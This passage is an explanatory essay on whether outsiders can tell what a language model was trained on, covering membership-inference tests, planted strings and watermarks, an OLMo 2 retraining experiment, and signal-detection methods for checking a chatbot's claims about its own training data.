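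Loss-based tests are even more sensitive to near-copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned many copies of a Pythia model on news articles. They set their test to wrongly flag 1% of absent articles when the data contained no similar article. When the data did contain a near-copy, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency report, the test flagged 99.7% of absent articles. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining didn't solve the problem. Paraphrases with little shared wording raised the error rate only from 5% to 10%. The test was very good at detecting whether the model had trained on some version of the article, and Liu and colleagues recommend that testers claim no more than that.

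A positive result for the blogger who reviewed *Madhouse* could come from a copy of her post on another site, so it would not show that a company had crawled her own site.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, a study from September 2026, examined how many copies of a text must be in the training data before the model's loss indicates that the text was used. The researcher took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels and looked up exactly how often each occurs in the training data of OLMo 2. The comparison sentences, which were not in the training data, were mostly the same kind of sentence with one word replaced by a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house".

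| Copies in the training data | AUC of the loss for a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

If the loss had reflected training on the sentences, the score should have risen with the number of copies, but it did not rise between 1 and 1,000 copies. The scores above 0.5 probably come from how the researcher made the non-members. Models gave the original sentence a lower loss than its edited version in over 90% of pairs, by about the same amount whether the original had appeared once or hundreds of times. Jane Austen's choice of word usually fits her sentence better than a substitute, and a model can recognize that without having trained on the sentence. The multiple-choice test may have the same problem, because it compares an author's wording with a paraphrase.

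The researcher also compared OLMo 2's and Pythia's losses on the same sentences, some of which are common in one model's training data and rare in the other's. If copies matter, the model that trained on more copies should have the lower loss. The rank correlation had the expected sign but was only −0.08 for models with about seven billion parameters, and accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The result for famous lines is stronger, but it rests on just twelve lines and is harder to interpret. Those lines are common in both collections, so the researcher can't separate the effect of the copies from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict.

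### The missing error rate

A court or a company would want to know how often a test accuses a developer wrongly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no one can soundly estimate this for an ordinary text that is already public. For a text *x*, the false-positive rate is

P( T(f, x) falls in S | f trained without x ),

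where *f* is the model, T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that counts as evidence of membership. The probability covers all the models that the same training process might have produced without *x*. To estimate it, someone would have to train the model again without *x*, probably several times. An outsider has only one model and doesn't know what else was in its data.

Testers therefore use other texts as a substitute, and Zhang and colleagues object to each of the usual choices. Texts written after the cutoff differ in date from the texts being tested. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source years earlier, in which case none of them were in the training data. An author could also compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but a model might score the published version higher because it is usually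 more polished.

Drafts have another, less obvious problem, which is that publishing a text changes what other people write, and that writing can end up in the training data even if the text does not. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every sentence of the novels from its training data, the model would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text of the novels, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter.

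### Planted strings and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues propose that authors plant something random in their work before they publish it. A news site could choose one code at random from a large set of N possible codes and hide it in a page. After the model's release, the site measures the model's loss on every code in the set, or on a large random sample, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the planted code, that code is no more likely to come near the top than any other. The probability that it ranks among the first *k* is then at most

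k / N.

With a million possible codes, a rank of 100 or better would occur by chance at most once in 10,000 times. This calculation requires no second model or knowledge of the training data, but it is valid only if the code was chosen at random and affected nothing else online, so a meaningless string works better than a character's name.

A planted string guards against false accusations, but it can easily miss real use. Cleaning software may delete hidden text before training, and the model may learn too little from a few copies to rank the string highly. The string also has to be in place before the developer collects the page, so the method can't help with books already in print.

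Watermarking spreads the random signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the author's software favours green words wherever it can. A model trained on enough of this text will also overuse green words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. A single author or publisher could easily supply 5% of a small fine-tuning dataset, but not 5% of several trillion tokens of pretraining data.

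They also accept word-for-word extraction as proof if the passage is long and unusual and the prompt doesn't reveal it. Extraction is the only one of these methods available to Sancton, and it works only if the model has memorised a good part of his book.

### A controlled test with OLMo 2

In October 2026, Banaei and Shahzad published a re-run of the final stage of OLMo 2's pretraining, which provides the second model that outsiders lack. That stage followed four trillion tokens of earlier training. Ai2 had released the model from just before the stage and the exact order of the data, so the researchers could repeat the stage with a few changes and compare the result with Ai2's own model.

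The 7,814 matched pairs were mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair were also similar in length. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, so the included and excluded documents differed only by chance. Each inserted document replaced a piece of the original data, and everything else stayed in the same order. The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document shared more than 40 consecutive words with the earlier training data.

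For each document *d*, the researchers calculated how much more probable it was under their model than under Ai2's:

τ(d) = ℓ_new(d) − ℓ_Ai2(d),

where ℓ is the average log probability per token. They then subtracted the result for the document left out from the result for its inserted partner. The difference averaged 0.0221, meaning that training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. There is no real doubt that the effect exists, as the average was 40 standard deviations away from what the coin flips alone would produce.

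But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than their average, so the scores of members and non-members overlapped heavily. With Ai2's model as the reference, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the test caught only 3.8% of members. A score that accounts for how much each document's tokens vary raised this to 8.8%.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high if members are rare. Suppose one in 500 candidate documents is a member. Among 100,000 documents, the test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 members and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members.

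The result depended heavily on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | – |
| OLMo 2 from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Ai2's run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Ai2's run with the same data and order | 0.767 | 13 |

Someone testing ChatGPT would have no reference as good as the last two, and the best test without a reference scored only 0.566.

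Some documents were easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition also helped a great deal. The average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the share of papers caught at 1% false positives rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. (These shares are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.)

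This is compatible with the September study, in which even hundreds of copies made no difference to the loss test. That study tested single sentences of up to 16 words, most of the copies had probably come long before the end of training, and it had no reference that matched the model so closely. Banaei and Shahzad tested whole documents inserted in the final stage, with a nearly identical model for comparison. A trace can therefore be present in the weights even though a test of the loss on one sentence would miss it.

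As in the earlier experiments on training order, the trace fades with further training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training removed much less. After both models went through Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to about 0.70. These results come from one small model and its last stage of pretraining, so they may not apply to much larger models or to documents from early in training.

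### Why a collection gives stronger evidence

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes the detection of a single text's membership as close to impossible, and the combination of weak signals across a whole dataset as a much easier statistical problem. The OLMo 2 experiment shows how much easier. The average difference within a pair is about 0.71 standard deviations. Differences between individual documents partly cancel when a tester averages over *n* pairs, so the standard error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The expected result, measured in standard errors, is

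z = 0.71 × √n.

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires z to be above 1.645. Because chance will sometimes lower the result, z must have an expected value of about 2.49 to pass that mark 80% of the time. Solving 0.71 × √n = 2.49 gives n ≈ 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. The test would then detect a developer's use of such a collection four times out of five, which is what the researchers mean by 80% power. It would wrongly report use one time in 20 if the developer had not used the collection. With 20 members and 20 non-members, comparing the average scores gave an AUC of 0.990.

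A blog with several hundred posts is a much better subject for this kind of test than one long book such as *Madhouse*. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, scoring the first 4,096 tokens instead of just the first 16 raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.73, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. More text evens out the variation between tokens, but most of the remaining variation is between whole documents, which a longer extract from the same document can't reduce.

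Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent difference between the two groups. Adding thousands of scientific papers to the training data made other scientific papers more probable too, by 0.042 per token on average, which is more than the 0.023 that a paper gained over its partner from being in the data itself. When the researchers compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would make the wrong result look more certain.

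The blogger would therefore need non-members that match her posts as closely as the pairs in the experiment matched each other. Her old posts have no such matches, and a set of rejected drafts would face the objections Zhang and colleagues raise. For future posts, she could do as Banaei and Shahzad did by writing more than she needs, pairing similar posts and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. She would also need access to the model's token probabilities and a good reference model. A positive result would then be sound evidence that the developer had used her blog or copies of it, but it would not identify any single post.

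## How to test a model's reports about its training

ChatGPT's statement that it trained on *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* is useful evidence only if ChatGPT answers yes more often about books in its training data than about similar books that OpenAI left out. Outsiders can't measure this for ChatGPT, but they can for a model with a public training record, by asking it about many texts that they know were or weren't in its training data.

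Psychologists have a similar problem with people who exaggerate what they know. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate their familiarity with 150 names, events, books and other items, 30 of which did not exist. Someone who claims to know most of the real items and few of the invented ones is probably well informed, while someone who claims to know nearly everything may just tend to say yes. The method scores accuracy and this tendency separately, and a test of a chatbot needs both scores.

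### Choosing the titles

The test needs a model that can answer questions and has a searchable training record, so an OLMo assistant is an obvious choice. The texts can be books, scientific papers or blog posts. The tester looks up each text in the record and sorts the texts into members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which were not. The tester should search for several passages from each text and drop any non-member that has a near-copy in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) does not accept such a text as a valid non-member.

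As in membership tests, the two groups have to match in date and genre. They also have to match in fame, or a model could score well by saying yes to famous titles. Two books by the same author from the same decade make a good pair. With an open record, the tester can measure fame directly by counting how often the training data mentions each title. Some books will have thousands of mentions in reviews and articles even though their text is absent, and these are the most useful non-members. To check the matching, the tester can train a simple program to sort the texts into the two groups using only title, author and year. If the program succeeds, the model could use the same clues.

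The test also needs invented titles. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 names and terms, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. People who rated a sample found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, so a model may reject them somewhat more easily than an obscure real title.

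### Asking the questions

The tester removes the system prompt and turns off web search so the model can't take its answer from either. The tester should keep the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, because users' conversations include them. *Who Put the I in AI?* found that leaving out these markers changed what models said about themselves more than any rewording of the question did.

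The question should specify the full text, for example "Was the full text of this book in your training data?", followed by the title and author. Otherwise, a model that had trained only on reviews of the book might say yes, which would be true in a sense but not what the author wants to know. Each question should go in a new conversation, because models tend to stick to their earlier answers.

The tester then asks a neutral version of the question, one that suggests yes ("You trained on this book, didn't you?") and one that suggests no. Wording can change the answers a great deal. The six models that Jung and Gonen tested on their full collection treated invented concepts as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the concepts existed, and in 33.4% when asked what they meant, which presumes that they exist. The tester should also use several languages, since models' answers about their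 own names depend on the language.

Repeating each question shows how much the answers vary by chance. Five wordings in two languages, asked five times each, give 50 answers per title. Because these answers all concern one title, they are not independent evidence about the model's accuracy. The tester should reduce them to a single result, such as the majority answer, and use the number of titles as the sample size.

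Many assistants will reply that they can't know what they trained on, and the tester should count these replies separately. With an open model, the tester can also compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, which gives a score even when the model would normally decline to answer.

A tester can also deal with a model's habit of saying yes by offering it a choice. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. Earlier work had found that such changes could make models more likely to say yes to any question about them. For training data, the tester can show the model a member and its matched non-member and ask which one the developer used. The tester should present each pair in both orders, in case the model prefers the first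 option.

### Scoring the answers

The following results are invented to show the calculation. A title counts as a yes if most of the model's answers to the neutral question were yes.

| Titles | Number asked about | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 82 |
| Real non-members | 100 | 61 |
| Invented titles | 50 | 15 |

A yes to a member is a hit, and a yes to a non-member is a false alarm. The hit rate H is 0.82 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.61. The usual measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

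d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. Here d′ is 0.92 − 0.28, or about 0.64. A model that said yes equally often to both groups would have a d′ of zero. Under the usual assumptions, 0.64 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67, so the model should pick the right book from a matched pair about two times in three.

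The tendency to say yes has its own measure:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

In this case c is about −0.60, and the negative sign means the model leans towards yes. If a leading question raises the hits to 93 and the false alarms to 80, the model says yes to more of the books it trained on, but d′ is still about 0.63. The question has made the model more ready to agree without making it better at telling those books from the others.

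An author wants to know how likely a yes is to be right. If π is the share of members among the titles someone might ask about, the answer is

P(member | yes) = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

A model might say yes to 82% of the titles that were in its training data and 61% of those that weren't. If half the titles tested were in the data, a yes is right 82/(82 + 61), or 57%, of the time, compared with 50% before asking. If only one title in ten was in the data, a yes is right 13% of the time. A no is somewhat more informative at these rates. When half the titles were in the data, a no is right 39 times out of 57, or 68%.

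The model accepted 30% of the invented titles, so it sometimes says yes without recognising a book. It accepted real non-members about twice as often, presumably because it recognised them. If the tester had used only invented titles as non-members, d′ would have been 1.44 and the model would have seemed to know its training data fairly well. But the test would mostly have shown that the model can tell real books from invented ones, as GPT-4 could with references.

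A low rate of false alarms does not by itself show that a model can tell real concepts from invented ones. In Jung and Gonen's test, Gemma 3 treated invented concepts as real in 73.3% of its answers, and Llama 3.1 did so in only 7.3%. However, models that declined more often to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones, so some of the difference between models comes from caution.

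With 100 titles in each group, d′ has a standard error of about 0.19, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 1.02. Hit rates of 0% or 100% make z infinite. The standard correction adds half a yes to the count and one to the number of titles, which makes the calculation possible but can't restore missing information. When Ranjan and colleagues tested models immediately on which words were their own, every model had a hit rate of almost 100%, so differences in d′ reflected only their false alarms.

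### A second model as a control

A d′ of 0.64 means that the answers carry some information about the training data. Because no matching is perfect, that information could still come from a good guess. The model may have learned, for instance, that developers often use books that are free online.

To check whether the first model is just guessing from the titles, the tester gives the same titles to a second model with different training data and asks whether the first model trained on them. Suppose the second model answers yes for 80 of the members and 62 of the non-members. Its d′ is about 0.54, even though it has no access to the first model's weights. Most of what looked like self-knowledge could therefore come from guessing based on the titles.

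The remaining difference of 0.10 is much smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.27 if the two models' errors are independent. On that assumption, detecting a real difference of this size four times out of five would take nearly 6,000 titles in each group. Fewer should be needed in practice, because both models answer about the same titles and will often make the same mistakes. The tester can also look only at the titles where the models disagree and count how often the training record supports each model.

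One control, from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), is to check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. Then they fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. In reverse, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Testing both directions matters because a model that wins in only one might just be better at prediction in general.

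The advantage was limited. Before this training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gave the most common answer. Even afterward, they could not predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints or doubts would change their answers. On this task, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

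The design suits questions about training data, but the definition of introspection in *Looking Inward* does not. It requires a fact that a stronger model could not report even if it had the first model's training data. A model with that data could look up whether a book is in it. The second model should therefore have the same public information as the first but no access to the first model's training data. It should also have its search tools turned off, and ideally should not have trained on descriptions of the first model's dataset.

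### Evidence for and against privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can merely because the two behave differently. They therefore compared nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting weights. Across 21 open models, they checked whether a model's answers to questions about grammar and likely next words matched the probabilities it gave to the sentences and words themselves. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this effect of similarity would predict.

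Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found evidence of privileged access in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a coming reply and working out which of five similar questions had produced an answer. Without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control for similarity in the way Song and colleagues did and, unlike Binder and colleagues, did not train the other models on the target's behaviour.

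Success on these tasks might not extend to questions about training data either. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own reply by simulation, internally computing the beginning of the reply and then reading off the second character. A model can do this because it has everything it needs to produce the reply, but it can't rerun its training to see whether a book was included.

Singh and colleagues, who think introspection requires more than privileged access, asked four open models to distinguish changes the researchers had made to the models' activations from unusual states caused by the prompt. The models often confused the two, so they may have been reporting only that something was odd. An author asking whether a model was trained on her book can mostly ignore this dispute. If the model's yes depended on a trace of the book, it would be useful evidence whether or not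 it counted as introspection.

A trace of this kind might be a general sense of familiarity. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which models could answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate. Most models were better than chance at passing on questions they would have got wrong, but the correlation between their choices and their knowledge never exceeded 0.32 (1 would be perfect). Some of this ability came from surface cues such as the length of the question. A model could use a similar signal to answer questions about books, but the signal would reflect how well the model knew a book, which it could also have learned about from reviews.

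Failure on the test is also limited evidence, because a model with a d′ of zero on questions about books might still have the relevant information in its weights. Rubin and colleagues found that early in the training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a later layer.

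The objection about similar models is hard to address in tests of training data, because models that closely resemble each other have usually trained on the same texts. Banaei and Shahzad's re-run of the final stage of OLMo 2's training offers a way to do it, since it produced a model nearly identical to Ai2's. A tester could ask both models whether they had trained on the inserted documents and on the matching documents that were left out. If only the new model said yes more often for the inserted documents, their fame could not explain the difference. Documents inserted eight times would make a better first test than those inserted once, which left only a faint trace.

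With less similar models, a tester could choose texts that one model trained on and the other didn't, much as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* did with single sentences, and ask each model whether it trained on them. A book's fame would make both models say yes more often, but only knowledge of their own training should make the model that trained on a book say yes more often than the one that didn't.

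### Asking models to recognise their training texts

*A Little Leak Will Sink a Great Ship* (2024) tested whether 25 models with documented training data, including versions of Llama, Pythia and OLMo, could identify text from that data. In this method, called self-detection, the prompt contained 16 labelled examples, half of them from the training data, followed by a new text for the model to classify. GPT-4 also made the same judgement about each model's training data, which is a form of the second-model control.

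| Texts | Models judging their own data | GPT-4 judging the same models' data |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Copyrighted texts | 64.6% | 59.0% |
| Test questions for AI models | 56.6% | 50.4% |

The models did better than three tests based on the loss, and better than GPT-4 on average in all three groups. On the face of it, this is evidence that a model can recognise its training data, and can do so better than an outsider.

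The way the non-members were made casts doubt on this conclusion. For copyrighted texts and test questions, GPT-4 paraphrased the members. For personal information, the researchers replaced numbers with random digits and had GPT-4 change the names and addresses. A model could therefore learn from the examples in the prompt to distinguish originals from altered versions, even if it retained nothing about its own training data. Even T5-small, a tiny model by current standards, reached 60.1% accuracy on personal information, which suggests some of the alterations were easy to spot. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the prompt contained no examples, and users who ask a chatbot about a book don't usually provide any.

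The comparison with GPT-4 only partly answers this objection. GPT-4's prompt was different because it named the model in question. The models' own scores also depended heavily on labelled examples, so their advantage of five or six points over GPT-4 is evidence of self-knowledge only if GPT-4 had the same examples. A better control would use originals published after training ended, and paraphrases of them. If a model still identified the originals as its training data, it would be responding to their style.

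Special training can also improve reports, as with the adapters of Shenoy and colleagues, but those reports need the same count of false alarms.

### What consistent answers show

People often test a chatbot's answer by asking the same question several times. If its answers about whether it was trained on a particular book vary between yes and no, at least some of them are wrong, so inconsistency is a good reason to doubt them. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a scripted reply will repeat it whether or not it is true. Some models, for example, give the same wrong name for themselves almost every time.

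A bias toward claiming too much knowledge can be as stable as knowledge itself. In a small preliminary study, Paulhus and colleagues tested 44 people twice, eight weeks apart. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.76 for accuracy and 0.80 for the tendency to claim knowledge.

Agreement between differently worded questions is better evidence than repetition of one question, because it rules out some effects of wording. But developers can also train a model to answer consistently across wordings. *Who Put the I in AI?* therefore treats consistent self-reports as a serious challenge to its sceptical conclusion only if training did not produce that consistency. The invented titles in the test described here are a simple way to check whether consistent answers can be trusted. If the model says yes to an invented book in every wording and language, an equally consistent yes about a real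 book deserves little trust.

### A short version without a laboratory

Someone with an ordinary chatbot account can still find out whether the chatbot says yes too easily:

1. Make up 20 plausible titles and authors in the same genre as the book in question, and search the web to confirm that they don't exist. Add some real titles that can't have been in the training data, such as books written after the model's release. A blogger can use drafts that she never put online.
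2. Turn off web search, memory and personal instructions. The chatbot's own system prompt will usually remain, although developer access often allows an empty one.
3. Ask the same neutral question about the full text of each title, including the real book, and start a new chat each time. Repeat the set at least three times, then try a leading version.
4. Count the yes answers for each group, and keep refusals separate.
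5. Ask another company's chatbot, also without web search, to guess whether the first one trained on each title.

If the chatbot says yes to 12 of the 20 invented titles, its yes about the real book is almost no evidence that it was trained on the book. If it rejects all 20, its yes is stronger evidence, but it could still wrongly say yes to as many as about 14% of such titles. If the second chatbot also says yes about the real book, the first one's answer could easily be a guess based on the book's fame.

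Invented titles are easier for a model to reject than real books it did not train on. In the worked example, the model wrongly claimed to have trained on 30% of the invented titles and 61% of the real books. The second rate is the relevant one for *Madhouse*, which is a real book. To measure that rate for ChatGPT, Sancton would need books that OpenAI did not use but that are as well known as *Madhouse* and from the same period, and he can't identify them without OpenAI's records.
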